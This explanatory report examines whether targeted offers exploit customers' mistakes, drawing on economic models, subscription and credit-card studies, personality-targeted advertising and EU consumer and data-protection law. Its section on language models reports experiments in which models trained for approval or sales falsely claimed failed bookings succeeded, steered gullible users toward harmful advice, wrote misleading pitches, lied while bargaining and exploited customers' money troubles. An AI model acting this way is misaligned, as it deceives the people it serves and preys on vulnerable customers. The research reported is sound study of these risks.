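Competition doesn't remove the overdraft fee, because people don't choose a bank by a fee they don't expect to pay. Banks compete on the account fee instead, and in this example they pay people to open accounts. As long as everyone gets the same offer, careful customers benefit from other people's mistakes. Tailoring ends this subsidy, so both groups lose while the banks still make no profit.

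In other markets, the effect on total welfare (customers' gains plus companies' profits) depends on whose behaviour the exploitation distorts:

- Lenders that profit from unexpected interest lend too much to careful and naive borrowers alike. Tailoring increases the excess for naive borrowers and reduces it for careful ones. Total welfare usually falls, because the harm from excessive lending grows faster than the excess itself.
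- Phone companies that charge for extra minutes cause careful customers to give up useful calls. A company that could identify these customers perfectly would drop the charge for them, which raises total welfare. Tailoring with imperfect information often lowers it.
- Car dealers that sell useless extras waste resources only on naive buyers, and offer the extras whether or not they know who is naive. Tailoring changes nothing.

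Total welfare stays the same if a phone company takes €100 from a naive customer by mistake, so it can hide the customer's loss. In all of these cases, knowing who is naive can make someone better off only by making someone else worse off. Heidhues and Kőszegi thought companies probably used such knowledge, but had little direct evidence of it in 2017.

### Products that look better than they are

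*When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2024) studies a different advantage: knowing which products make a good first impression. In its model, a platform repeatedly offers a user one of several products at a price it chooses. Each product is either high quality, worth 1 to the user, or low quality, worth 0. Low-quality products eventually produce bad news, such as a breakdown or a hidden cost, but some are "glossy" at first, which hides the bad news. The gloss wears off at a rate ρ, so it lasts 1/ρ on average.

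The user knows that glossy products exist but becomes more confident the longer a product goes without bad news. Suppose half of all products are good, half of the bad ones are glossy, and the gloss never wears off. The user is at first 50% sure that a product is good, and this rises towards 67% if no bad news arrives, because bad news would eventually reveal a bad product without gloss. A platform that knows the product is glossy also knows that it is worthless, even as the user becomes more willing to pay for it.

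The platform can find out which products are glossy from the purchases, page visits and reviews of similar users. In the model it learns this perfectly, which makes the platform more powerful than a real one. The effect on the user depends on how long the gloss lasts:

- If it wears off quickly, the data helps both sides. The platform can't earn much from products that soon disappoint, so it guides the user to better ones.
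- If it lasts a long time, the platform's profit rises and the user is worse off.
- If it lasts a long time and the platform adds more products, the user is worse off still, because the platform has more glossy products to choose from.

These results depend on the user not realising what the platform knows. A more suspicious user might wonder why the platform was showing this product instead of the one that seemed best. If users reasoned like this, the platform might not be able to use its data at all.

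More data helps customers when the company profits by giving them what they want. A phone company that knows a customer travels every month can offer them a suitable roaming package. It can use the same travel records to identify customers who always forget to switch the package off when they come home.

### Language models trained for approval and sales

These theories assume that the company already knows about people's mistakes. Experiments with language models have tested whether training can find such mistakes when it rewards only approval or a sale.

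In an early experiment, Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by another language model (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). After each round of conversations, training made well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely. In one task, the model tried to book tickets with a tool that always failed. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to ask whether they really wanted to go.

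The most relevant test used conversations about problems such as drug abuse. Only 2% of the simulated users gave good ratings to replies that encouraged harmful behaviour. The model learned to give such replies to those users and appropriate advice to the others. It identified them from background descriptions, which often suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The targeting also worked when the descriptions did not mention gullibility, so the model used other details as proxies. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

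Williams and colleagues created users who would reward bad advice. Their experiment shows that a system can learn through training to identify such users among others, but it doesn't show how many real customers resemble them.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to sell. They took 1,024 descriptions of electronic goods from Amazon and had a model write competing sales pitches for each. Twenty simulated customers with different personalities, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between the pitches, and the model learned to imitate the winners. In a second version, it also learned to predict the customers' comments. El and Zou then tested the trained models against the originals on 1,024 other products, and used GPT-4o to look for claims that misrepresented the product:

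| Model and training | Share of contests won against the original | Misleading pitches before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, winning pitches | 56.3% | 2.28% → 2.41% |
| Llama, pitches and comments | 55.9% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Qwen, winning pitches | 50.1% | 0.91% → 1.43% |
| Qwen, pitches and comments | 50.5% | 0.91% → 1.27% |

In one case, the trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone. The models had been instructed to stay truthful.

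The paper's headline is that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from two different kinds of training, shown in the first and second rows of the table respectively. The 14.0% rise amounts to about three more misleading pitches per thousand. Under the first kind of training, Qwen's misleading pitches rose by more than half but it sold hardly any more, so the false claims don't seem to explain the sales.

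People also preferred the trained Llama's pitches to the original's, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). Training on simulated customers can therefore produce text that persuades real ones, though this result doesn't show whether the misleading parts persuaded them.

The closest thing to a replication is a bargaining experiment in *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), which trained another small model, Qwen3-8B, to haggle over goods such as rice and soap. Each side had a private limit, the worst price it could accept without losing money. The reward was the trained side's share of the gap between the two limits, and it included nothing about lying. Training the seller moved the price in its favour by 35% to 47% of this gap, depending on the method. The seller's honesty, as rated by a judge model, fell by up to 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 4. With one method,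 the average price was above the buyer's limit, so the buyer, an untrained model, lost money on average.

Training for profit made the small model less honest, but the trained sellers' success didn't depend only on lying. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues removed the written messages and left only the price offers, these sellers still got better prices, although they closed far fewer deals. Dishonesty also didn't reliably make models better at bargaining. Among larger models without this training, those that knew the other side's limit often misled it but got worse prices than their uninformed opponents.

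All these training experiments used simulated customers, who may not behave like real ones. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) compares simulated users with real purchase outcomes.

### Sales and shopping agents

*Learning to Sell* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a larger model than earlier work, a seller with 30 billion parameters. The seller learned to refuse low opening offers and bargain for better ones. It finished with a higher reward than GPT-5.4, which closed more deals but accepted worse prices. A company can therefore train a fairly small model to sell more profitably than a much larger general-purpose one.

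A model may exploit people even without such training if a company gives it a sales goal. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, asked 15 models to advise customers in 540 everyday situations with two options each. They first recorded which option each model recommended on its own, then told it to get the customer to choose the other. In one example, a customer who was short of money had to choose between a $150 travel voucher and a $420 refund. The model recommended the refund 20 times out of 20 when it had no goal. When told to promote the voucher, it cited the customer's lack of money as a reason to take it.

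To check whether models targeted weaknesses, Jiang and colleagues paired each message with a nearly identical one that stated the opposite, such as "Money is not an issue for me right now." Fourteen models promoted the company's choice, and twelve of them used distress or money trouble to do so. Across the nine models with downloadable weights, the goal increased the use of the customer's situation as a sales argument, and the increase was 10.4 percentage points larger for people short of money than for people who weren't. For distress, the difference was 6.7 points. Promising the model 100 points for success and asking it to think about the customer's wants and fears increased these differences to 15.8 and 11.6 points.

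However, the models were slightly less likely to exploit people who said they didn't understand the subject than people who said they did. GPT-6.1-sol promoted the company's choice in at most 2.1% of replies, so developers can prevent much of this behaviour. The study measured what the models wrote in single replies, not what customers then did.

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 regular readers pick an e-book from a real catalogue in which a random fifth of the books were "sponsored". When a search page put sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of people chose one, about what chance would produce. When a chatbot promoted them in conversation, 61.2% did. Labelling the books as sponsored and warning people beforehand lowered this to 55.5%, but the change was not statistically significant. A chatbot told to hide its intentions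 persuaded fewer people, 40.7%, but readers hardly ever identified which books it was promoting.

Because the sponsored books were a random selection, they were no worse than the others on average. The experiment therefore shows how far a chatbot can steer people, but not that it harmed them. If a seller sponsored its most overpriced products instead, the same influence would make customers lose money.

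Results like these can be sensitive to technical details. Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated an earlier study in which most leading models recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price of the alternative. They found three hidden faults in how the evaluation was run, each changing a reported rate by tens of per cent.

### Refunds, departures and reputation

A company that sells Y instead of X may have to deal with unhappy customers later. Suppose the company counts only sales that customers don't return, as Tannenbaum did for refunds during the trial of the sales agent Javo. If a share r of buyers return Y and nobody returns X, Y produces 0.95 × (1 − r) lasting sales per proposal, compared with 0.73 for X. The system still picks Y unless more than about 23% of buyers return it.

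A company also loses future profit when disappointed customers leave. Suppose each sale brings in a profit M, and every customer who isn't disappointed brings in a further profit F later. If all buyers of Y discover their mistake and leave, X yields more total profit once F exceeds about 30% of M. If only half of them discover it, F has to exceed about 87% of M. If fewer than 23% do, Y is more profitable however large F is.

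Refunds and departures therefore protect people well against mistakes they soon notice, such as buying a jacket that doesn't fit. They do little about a forgotten subscription, or an insurance policy whose exclusions matter only to the few who make a claim. People may also keep a product even after learning how the seller influenced them. When Salvi and colleagues told readers which books the chatbot had promoted, the share who kept their book instead of taking a dollar fell by only about 5 percentage points, though many may have kept the book because they liked it.

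Reputation can help because a few complaints warn many other customers. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulated a marketplace in which language models wrote product listings. Under competitive pressure, 63% to 80% of their output was partly or wholly invented by the study's measure, even when they were instructed to be honest. The platform couldn't check the claims, but it could lower a seller's rating, which reduced its sales, when the seller got more complaints than honest sellers get by mistake. The models invented much less once they lost sales to this penalty and a note prompted them to reconsider what they had done. The simulation also assumes that buyers check trusted sellers' claims less carefully. A highly rated seller therefore gets fewer complaints for the same lie, so it takes a harsher penalty to deter that seller equally.

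### Competition and customers who learn

An honest rival can fail to win over exploited customers by explaining their mistakes to them, as the competitive bank market above shows. A careful customer would gain $5.00 at an honest bank that charged nothing for accounts or overdrafts, but gains $5.13 at a bank that overcharges other people and spends the proceeds on cheap accounts. If the honest bank taught a naive customer to avoid overdrafts, that customer would then gain more at the overcharging bank.

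Competition can also reward exaggeration directly. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) studied brands competing for recommendations from language models and found incentives like those in a prisoner's dilemma. Each brand gains by using authoritative-sounding marketing language, including invented clinical evidence, but all of them are worse off when they all do it. In head-to-head comparisons, such language had about the same effect as adding 0.17 points to a product's rating.

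Learning from experience protects customers better. According to *A model of behavioral manipulation*, a summary of the theory of glossy products, users who discover and correct their misunderstandings have the same effect as gloss that wears off quickly. People can learn this way about games or groceries because they buy them often, but they get much less practice with mortgages. A company with a steady supply of new customers can also keep profiting from a mistake that its old customers no longer make.

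Shopping agents that work for the customer could make up for some of the customer's missing experience by reading the exclusions or remembering to cancel the trial. But the invented clinical evidence in *Incumbent Advantage* swayed language models, so an agent can make its own mistakes. A seller's system could learn to exploit those too, since sales records don't distinguish an agent's mistaken acceptance from a person's.

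## What does the evidence show about offers that exploit customers?

Companies earn a great deal from customers who make mistakes, and credit card issuers have sent worse offers to people who seem more likely to make them. There is much less evidence on whether machine learning causes this. To show that an offer recommender exploits people, a study would have to trace every step from the system's choice of offer to a loss for the customer that earns the company money. Each of the following studies covers only some of those steps.

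### Subscriptions that people forget to cancel

When a payment card expires or is lost, its owner usually has to give each subscription service the new card's details. For a short time, doing nothing ends the subscription instead of renewing it. Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025) used this in *Selling Subscriptions* to estimate how much companies earn from customers who no longer want their subscriptions.

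Researchers studied about 635,000 subscriptions to ten popular services, using records from a large American card network for August 2017 to December 2021. The services, which the researchers had agreed not to name, sell things like entertainment, home security and newspapers. A service lost about 2% of its original subscribers in an ordinary month, but about 8% in each of the two months around a card replacement.

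There is little sign that people simply moved their subscriptions to another card. Spending on groceries and petrol returned to its old level soon after the new card arrived, so most people seem to have kept using the account as before.

To estimate the money value of the cancellations, Einav and colleagues assumed that the value of a service to each subscriber drifts over time. They also assumed that a subscriber considers whether the service is still worth its price with probability λ in an ordinary month, and with certainty in the month when the card changes. The estimates of λ average 0.18 across the ten services. At that rate, if 100 people stop wanting a service, about 30 are still paying six months later.

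They then simulated ten years of subscriptions twice, once with the estimated λ and once with subscribers who notice every month:

| Service | Months subscribed, estimated attention | Months subscribed, full attention | Extra revenue from inattention |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 14.2 | 3.9 | 230% |
| G | 23.8 | 20.4 | 14% |
| I | 54.7 | 3.9 | 116% |
| Average of all ten | 34.0 | 13.2 | 87% |

The month columns exclude people who would have stayed for all ten years anyway. If service B cost $10 a month, a typical subscriber would pay $142 instead of $39.

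The result depends on why people don't cancel. In a second model, subscribers notice the charge every month but keep paying because cancelling is a nuisance. This model fits the data about as well as the first for half of the services and slightly worse for the rest, and its estimate of the extra revenue averages 120%. Einav and colleagues think inattention is probably the more important cause, though they call their evidence for this circumstantial.

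The extra revenue is also larger than the customers' loss. Someone who pays $10 a month for a service that is now worth $7 to them loses $3 a month, while the company receives $10. The first model may also overstate the effect of inattention, because it assumes that everyone whose subscription lapsed when their card was replaced no longer wanted it. Some may just not have got round to entering the new number. However, some companies receive new card details automatically, so some customers never had to decide, and allowing for this makes the estimated effect larger.

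This study shows that a system rewarded for lifetime value would have a lot to gain from finding people who forget to cancel. It doesn't cover machine-learned targeting, because it begins after people have subscribed and doesn't examine how the companies chose their offers.

### Customers who expect to forget

A company can exploit people's forgetfulness only if they sign up, and some may not sign up because they know they will forget. *Sophisticated Consumers with Inertia* (Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain, 2026) tested this with 1.4 million readers of a large European newspaper in the summer of 2018.

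Readers who reached the newspaper's paywall got a randomly assigned trial offer, which lasted two or four weeks and cost nothing or 99 cents. For some readers, the trial turned into a paid subscription unless they cancelled. For others, it ended unless they renewed. The full price was €19.99 a month and later rose to €34.99. The researchers followed the readers for 20 months after the trial.

About 22 in every 10,000 readers offered automatic renewal took out a subscription of any kind during the trial period, compared with about 34 in every 10,000 offered automatic cancellation. So automatic renewal deterred roughly a third of the people who would otherwise have subscribed, even though they could have avoided it by cancelling on time.

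Those who accepted automatic renewal often stayed longer than they wanted. Miller and colleagues estimate that a forgetful subscriber who wants to leave has an 85% chance of not cancelling in any given month. This is close to the card data, in which subscribers failed to notice 82% of the time on average.

The group that got the two-week trial for 99 cents shows how misleading a company's own records can be:

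| | Automatic renewal | Automatic cancellation |
|---|---|---|
| Readers who saw the offer | 211,563 | 211,319 |
| Took the trial | 182 | 475 |
| Still subscribed in the next two weeks | 85 | 75 |
| Share of those 85 or 75 who visited the site in those weeks | 49% | 91% |

Among everyone who saw the offer, automatic renewal produced only ten more subscribers than a trial without it. It looks about three times as effective when only people who took the trial are counted, because 47% of them stayed, compared with 16% without automatic renewal. About half of the subscribers with automatic renewal didn't open the newspaper during the first two weeks after the trial.

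The advantage in subscriptions disappeared within about a year. Over the whole period, readers who had seen an automatic-renewal offer were 23% less likely ever to subscribe. Even counting only the 20 months after the trial, they were 7% less likely to subscribe. Some readers apparently formed a lower opinion of the newspaper and didn't come back. The contract raised revenue in the short term, so a system optimised over a short period would have favoured it.

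Miller and colleagues also estimated how many readers expect to forget to cancel. Their model sorts readers into people who cancel when they want to, people who know they will probably forget, and naive people who will probably forget but think they won't. In the main estimate, 46% of readers are forgetful, and only 8% of those, or about 4% of all readers, are naive. The estimate rises to as much as 11% depending on whom the researchers count as a subscriber.

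Naive readers are much more common among the people who end up paying. In the main estimate, they make up as many as 20% of automatic-renewal subscribers in the first months at full price, because readers who know they are forgetful tend to avoid the contract. Studies that look only at existing subscribers can therefore overstate how naive customers are in general. Einav and colleagues accept that this applies to their own work, which takes the original subscribers as given. They write that the true effect on revenue would be smaller if people anticipate their forgetfulness.

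The low estimate of naivety is less secure than the drop in sign-ups. It rests on the assumption that people either predict their forgetfulness exactly or ignore it completely. In an alternative model, the hassle of cancelling varies, and some people underestimate it without ignoring it. Under that model, 77% of readers count as naive, with a confidence interval from 13% to 80%. It fits the data worse than the main model, but it shows how much the estimate depends on the definition of naivety.

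The newspaper's offer was also unusually clear. Of 101 people recruited online and shown examples, 98 could tell whether the trial would renew automatically. People can't avoid a condition they haven't noticed, so a company that hides the renewal in small print might exploit many more customers.

### Credit card offers by post

American credit card companies have done something close to this, according to Ru and Schoar (2020) in *Do Credit Card Companies Screen for Behavioral Biases*. They used a market-research panel of more than 4,000 households a month, which were paid to pass on every credit card offer they received by post. The panel collected more than 1.3 million offers from 1999 to 2016. The main analysis covers about 850,000 offers sent before the financial crisis, and the results are similar when the later years are included.

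Software read the scanned letters and recorded both the terms and where they appeared. Here is how often an offer that included a given feature mentioned it on the front page or the envelope:

| Feature | On the front |
|---|---|
| Cash back or air miles | 100% |
| Introductory rate of zero | 90% |
| Annual fee | 78% |
| Ordinary interest rate | 28% |
| Fee for exceeding the credit limit | 7% |
| Fee for paying late | 6% |
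| Penalty interest rate | 4% |

The penalty rate averaged 26%, about twice the ordinary rate of 12%. Late fees were lower on average in the few letters that mentioned them on the front.

More importantly, credit card offers differed with the recipient's education, even after Ru and Schoar accounted for income, credit score and age. Compared with people who hadn't finished high school, people with graduate degrees received offers with late fees about 65 cents (2%) lower and fees for exceeding the credit limit about $1.18 (4%) lower. Their offers were 11% less likely to include a low introductory rate and had higher annual fees, which are easy to see. They were also 2.6 percentage points more likely to mention the late fee on the front, a large difference given that only 6% of letters do so.

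Letters to less educated people used simpler language on the front and more complicated language on the back, where most of the fees were listed. These differences appear within the same bank's offers, so they don't arise only because some banks specialise in less educated customers. Less educated people were also more likely to receive an offer that was worse in every respect than another offer from the same bank at the same time.

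Ru and Schoar give two reasons to doubt the innocent explanation that people who are short of money sensibly choose cards that cost little now and more later. First, a bank that wanted to attract such people would presumably advertise the terms they were looking for instead of moving them to the back of the offer. Second, among people with the same level of education, those with higher incomes and better credit scores tended to get the offers with more of the cost at the end, the opposite of what this explanation predicts.

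Ru and Schoar also studied what happened when American states made unemployment insurance more generous, which made customers who lost their jobs less likely to default. Afterwards, the share of offers with low introductory rates rose by 18.9% and late fees rose by 2.7%. Banks also moved more of the unattractive terms to the back of the letters, in smaller type, and the changes were larger for less educated people. The smaller type is hard to explain by stronger competition for safer customers, although that might explain the increase in introductory rates. Ru and Schoar conclude that the risk of default normally restrains banks, because a borrower who doesn't understand the cost of a loan may be unable to repay it. If they are right, more generous unemployment insurance also made it less risky for banks to exploit the households it was meant to protect.

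The differences in fees are small. Someone who paid late four times a year would pay an extra $2.60 in late fees. The study's data cover the offers people received by post, but not who accepted them or which fees they later paid, so they can't be used to measure how much people actually lost. Ru and Schoar cite an earlier analysis of more than 4 million card transactions, in which customers paid an average of about $14 a month in fees, not counting interest. These fees fell by about 75% as customers learned to avoid them, but this took four years.

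The study also can't show that the banks used machine learning. Ru and Schoar mention it as one of the tools that make such targeting easier, and banks can buy mailing lists with details much like those in the panel. But a manager with a few lists and two versions of a letter could have produced the same pattern. The banks may not even have set out to target or confuse less educated people. They could have arrived at these offers by testing different letters and keeping whichever brought in the most profit from each list.

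### Would a learned policy pick out naive customers?

Miller and colleagues came closest to testing whether machine learning would do this. After the newspaper experiment, they simulated a newspaper that uses readers' browsing histories to decide who gets automatic renewal. They trained causal forests, the method described earlier for estimating uplift, on 54 features, such as how many pages a reader had opened in each section before reaching the paywall. The simulated newspaper gave a reader automatic renewal whenever the forests predicted this would do better than automatic cancellation.

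They also used the forests to label readers as naive if automatic renewal wouldn't put them off taking the trial but would keep them subscribed for the first month at full price.

| What the newspaper maximises | Naive readers given automatic renewal | Other readers given it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of subscribers after the trial | 30% | 11% |
| Revenue | 70% | 79% |

A newspaper that maximised subscribers would give the contract to naive readers almost three times as often as to others. This fits the theory that a system can find people's mistakes without being designed to, since its objective doesn't include naivety. But naivety explained very little of who got which contract, and how much a reader was likely to use the newspaper mattered far more.

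A newspaper that maximised revenue would offer naive readers the automatic-renewal contract slightly less often than other readers. Among readers with the same predicted usage, it would, like the other newspaper, offer the contract to naive readers more often, but only by about 3 percentage points. It would still expose many more naive readers to the contract than the other newspaper, because it would offer it to nearly everyone. A system can therefore exploit many people without singling them out, and a check that only compares how it treats different groups would miss this.

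The simulation has serious limits. Nobody asked the readers what they expected to do, so the labels are predictions from browsing data, and mistakes in them would hide some of the targeting. Browsing data may also predict forgetfulness poorly. A company that knows which of its customers have paid for unused subscriptions before could probably predict it better.

One such clue in the card data is the use of cash advances, an expensive way to borrow that economists treat as a sign of low financial sophistication. About 1.4% of the people in Einav and colleagues' study had taken one. When their cards changed, their subscriptions fell more sharply than other people's, and the estimated effect of inattention on revenue was considerably larger for them. Demographic data about customers' neighbourhoods showed no meaningful differences. A company might therefore learn more about who forgets to cancel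 from a record of a cash advance than from a customer's postcode. It is unknown whether any of the ten services had or used such information.

### Messages fitted to personality

Companies can also change how they present an offer. The best-known test is *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017), which used three Facebook advertising campaigns that reached about 3.7 million people.

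Facebook let advertisers target people by the pages they had "liked", but not by personality. The researchers had personality test results for millions of users, so they could calculate the average personality of the people who liked each page. Fans of the science-fiction series *Stargate*, for example, tended to be introverted. The researchers then aimed advertisements at people who liked particular pages. This method used a simple average and one "like" per person, so it was much cruder than a machine-learned profile.

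In the first campaign, a British beauty retailer showed women advertisements written for extraverts or for introverts. In the second, a crossword app used advertisements written for people with high or low "openness", which roughly means a taste for new ideas and experiences. The percentages are the shares of people reached who bought something or installed the app:

| Audience | Saw the matching advertisement | Responded | Saw the other advertisement | Responded |
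|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introverted women | 762,197 | 0.016% | 762,218 | 0.008% |
| Extraverted women | 814,308 | 0.014% | 791,270 | 0.011% |
| High openness | 29,277 | 0.48% | 27,763 | 0.54% |
| Low openness | 18,210 | 0.96% | 8,926 | 0.41% |

Matching advertisements led to 54% more purchases, or about five more for every 100,000 women reached. The campaign had 390 purchases in all. The difference still mattered to the retailer, which paid about £8 in advertising for each purchase with the matching advertisements and between £10 and £16 with the others. Matching had no effect on how many women clicked.

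The crossword result came entirely from people with low openness. Those with high openness responded slightly less to the advertisement meant for them, though that difference could easily be due to chance.

The third campaign compared a puzzle game's usual slogan, which promised "intense action", with a gentler one meant for introverts. The game's audience was mostly introverted, and the gentler slogan led to about 15% more installations. Since there was no extraverted audience for comparison, this campaign alone can't show whether the slogan suited introverts or was just better in general. The researchers give additional evidence that it wasn't only better in general.

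Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson objected that these were not proper experiments. An advertiser on Facebook picks an audience, but Facebook's software selects which members see each advertisement, favouring those likely to respond. If it showed the lively advertisement mostly to students and the quiet one mostly to their mothers, any difference in sales could come from who saw the advertisements rather than from the match with personality. The researchers adjusted for age, but that removes only the differences that age explains.

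In their *Reply to Eckles et al*, Matz and her colleagues agreed that such software can distort field studies, but argued that it was very unlikely to explain their results. To produce them, the software would have to favour the matching advertisement in both audiences, which is a more complicated error than finding better customers for one of the two advertisements.

The numbers in the table support this defence better for the retailer than for the crossword app. The retailer's two advertisements reached almost equal numbers of introverted women. But the app's matching advertisement reached twice as many people with low openness as its other advertisement, and this is the only audience in which matching clearly worked for the app. These numbers can't prove whether the advertisements in each pair reached similar kinds of people, but the imbalance is a reason to trust the crossword result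 less.

Later work has strengthened the objection. The American Marketing Association's *Can You Trust Your Ad Data* (2025) describes a study that used simulations and a real campaign to show that a platform's comparison of two advertisements doesn't support the same conclusions as a randomised experiment. Advertisers can still use the comparison to find out which advertisement will sell more under the same settings, but it is a problem if they want to know why one sold more.

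Newer studies avoid the platform by recruiting people directly, and use language models to match messages to people. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT write messages for people with particular psychological profiles. Across seven tests with 1,788 participants, the personalised messages had more influence than non-personalised ones. With a language model writing the messages, a company no longer needs a copywriter for each type of customer.

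In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, a language model scored ten real political advertisements on how much they would appeal to people with high openness. In two groups, of 440 and 804 people, the match between an advertisement's score and a person's openness helped predict how persuasive that person rated it. However, an advertisement that someone rates as persuasive may not change what they do.

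None of these campaigns tried to sell people something bad for them. They advertised cosmetics, crosswords and a puzzle game, which are, in the first study's words, relatively uncontroversial. Matz and colleagues warn that the same method could aim casino advertisements at people whose personality makes them prone to problem gambling. This is plausible because the method does not depend on the product. However, they measured its effects on people with no particular vulnerability, who may simply have preferred an advertisement that suited them.

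### Customers who gain

Targeting can also leave customers better off by giving them a product they want for less, even if the company's only aim is to raise its profit. The discounts at *The Boston Globe* and the home-decor retailer probably helped some people in this way.

But those experiments measured revenue and purchases, so their results can't show how large the gain was or whether it outweighed the losses of shoppers who got smaller coupons than before. Companies have little reason to make that comparison.

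Targeting may also help people find products they want. Dickinson cites a 2024 review by the legal scholar John Yun of what happened after the European Union's privacy law, the GDPR, restricted the use of personal data. Companies collected less data and tracked people less, but customers had more trouble finding products, developers released fewer new apps, and small companies struggled to compete with established brands.

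But this evidence covers the whole online economy, and averages can hide large differences between people. Dickinson himself thinks the same technology helps swindlers by letting them show a fraudulent offer only to the people most likely to believe it, at almost no cost for each additional victim. A law that restricted data could make shopping slightly harder for most people and still save a few from heavy losses.

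Automatic renewal is also a mixed case. Einav and colleagues note that it is convenient for people who want to keep a service, and that having to renew by hand each month would be a nuisance. They estimate that asking subscribers to actively renew every six months would remove a little under half of the extra revenue that comes from inattention.

### The estimate of €7.9 billion

In March 2026 BEUC, a European consumer organisation that campaigns for stricter rules, published *Towards the Digital Fairness Act*, a short list of recommendations for a planned EU law. It puts the recent financial harm to consumers from unfair online practices at €7.9 billion a year or more, which is about €17.50 for each of the EU's roughly 450 million inhabitants. The document doesn't explain who calculated the figure or how.

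Whatever its origin, the figure can't be used as an estimate of the harm from targeted offers. BEUC applies it to unfair digital practices as a whole, and its recommendations cover a very wide range of them:

- websites designed to mislead people or keep them online
- virtual currencies in games that hide what things cost
- influencers who don't label their advertising
- compulsory fees that appear only during the purchase
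- tickets resold far above their original price

A company can do all of these without knowing anything about the customer. Personalisation is one practice among several. BEUC reports that companies trade profiles with labels such as "eating disorder" and "fragile senior", which is disturbing, but it does not estimate how much money people with those labels lose through the offers they receive. A company could use such a label to target a weakness, but to show that it did, researchers would also need to know which offers those people got and what other customers got instead.

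Even a full account of customers' losses wouldn't isolate the effect of targeting, because that effect depends on what the company would do otherwise. In the simulation with newspaper readers, a system that maximised revenue gave automatic renewal to 70% of naive readers. Targeting would protect the other 30% if the newspaper would otherwise have offered automatic renewal to everyone, but it would expose the 70% if the newspaper would otherwise have let every trial end by itself.

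## Which targeted offers does European Union law forbid?

European Union (EU) law lets companies use machine learning to target offers, within limits. Consumer law forbids them from misleading or pressuring people into buying, and data protection law restricts what they may do with personal data. The AI Act bans some systems that manipulate or exploit people, but only if significant harm is likely. In November 2026 the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, published a draft that would replace the main consumer law and add rules on personalised advertisements and prices.

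### Misleading and aggressive offers

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 applies whether an offer comes from software, a letter or a call-centre agent. It forbids misleading practices, such as fake deadlines, and aggressive ones, such as harassment. A general clause also forbids practices that are likely to "materially distort" consumers' behaviour and that fall short of the care people can reasonably expect from a trader.

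A company materially distorts someone's behaviour if it appreciably impairs their ability to make an informed decision and so causes them to make a decision they would not otherwise have made. A holdout group can help to show that an offer changed people's decisions, but not that it impaired their ability to make informed ones.

According to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), which draw on consumer law to interpret the AI Act, an authority need only show that a practice is likely to affect the average consumer, not that it changed anyone's decision. Accurate information can also mislead if the company presents it in a distorting way, for example by mentioning only the one month when a phone customer's bill was high.

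In EU law, the average consumer is a reasonably well-informed, observant and careful person. Because this is a legal standard rather than a statistical one, nobody has to show that a certain percentage of customers misunderstood an offer. In a 2024 ruling about the Italian lender Compass Banca, the EU's Court of Justice accepted that cognitive biases can impair even this person's decisions.

The average-consumer standard suits advertisements that everybody sees better than it suits offers that software picks for one person. The average consumer would probably understand a trial offer as clear as the one Miller and colleagues studied, even if a recommender showed it mostly to people who forget to cancel.

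The directive gives more protection to people who are vulnerable because of "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity". If a company could foresee that its practice would mainly affect a clearly identifiable group of such people, the authority asks how an average member of that group would respond.

Being short of money isn't on this list, but it can matter under the rules on aggressive practices. These cover a trader who knows of a misfortune or circumstance serious enough to impair the customer's judgement and exploits it. A lender that deliberately waits until a customer's account runs empty clearly knows about the circumstance. It is less clear that a lender knows about it when its software has learned that people who frequently check their balance accept more loans.

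### Limits on using the customer profile

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines profiling as the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person, such as their finances, preferences or behaviour. Using a customer's profile to estimate the probability that they will accept an offer is therefore profiling.

A company needs a legal basis to use customers' data in this way. In marketing, it usually relies on consent or on "legitimate interests", which means it has a genuine reason to use the data and the customer's rights don't outweigh that reason. A newspaper can often rely on legitimate interests when it considers which plans a subscriber has bought before. But in 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that Meta, the owner of Facebook, needed consent to personalise advertisements with data about what its users did elsewhere online. Consent is valid only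 if people give it freely and know what they are agreeing to.

Customers can also object to direct marketing at any time without giving a reason. The company must then stop the marketing and any profiling connected with it. This right protects only the people who use it, and someone who hasn't noticed a monthly charge is unlikely to think about how the company chose the offer.

The GDPR gives extra protection to some data, including data on health, religion, ethnic origin and sexual orientation. A company usually needs explicit consent to use such data for marketing. The Digital Services Act (DSA) forbids online platforms to use it for profiled advertising. This ban applies even if the platform has a valid basis under the GDPR, according to *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) from the EDPB, the board that brings together Europe's data protection authorities.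 Profile labels such as "short of money" or "forgets to cancel" normally don't reveal health data, unlike "eating disorder". They may still be more useful to a company that wants to exploit people.

The GDPR also restricts decisions that software makes without human involvement if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The EDPB doesn't rule out that a recommender's choice of content on an online platform can be such a decision, especially when it can have serious consequences. By the same reasoning, choosing which of two newspaper plans to offer someone would hardly qualify, but repeatedly steering someone in debt towards a ruinous loan might.

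### What the AI Act bans

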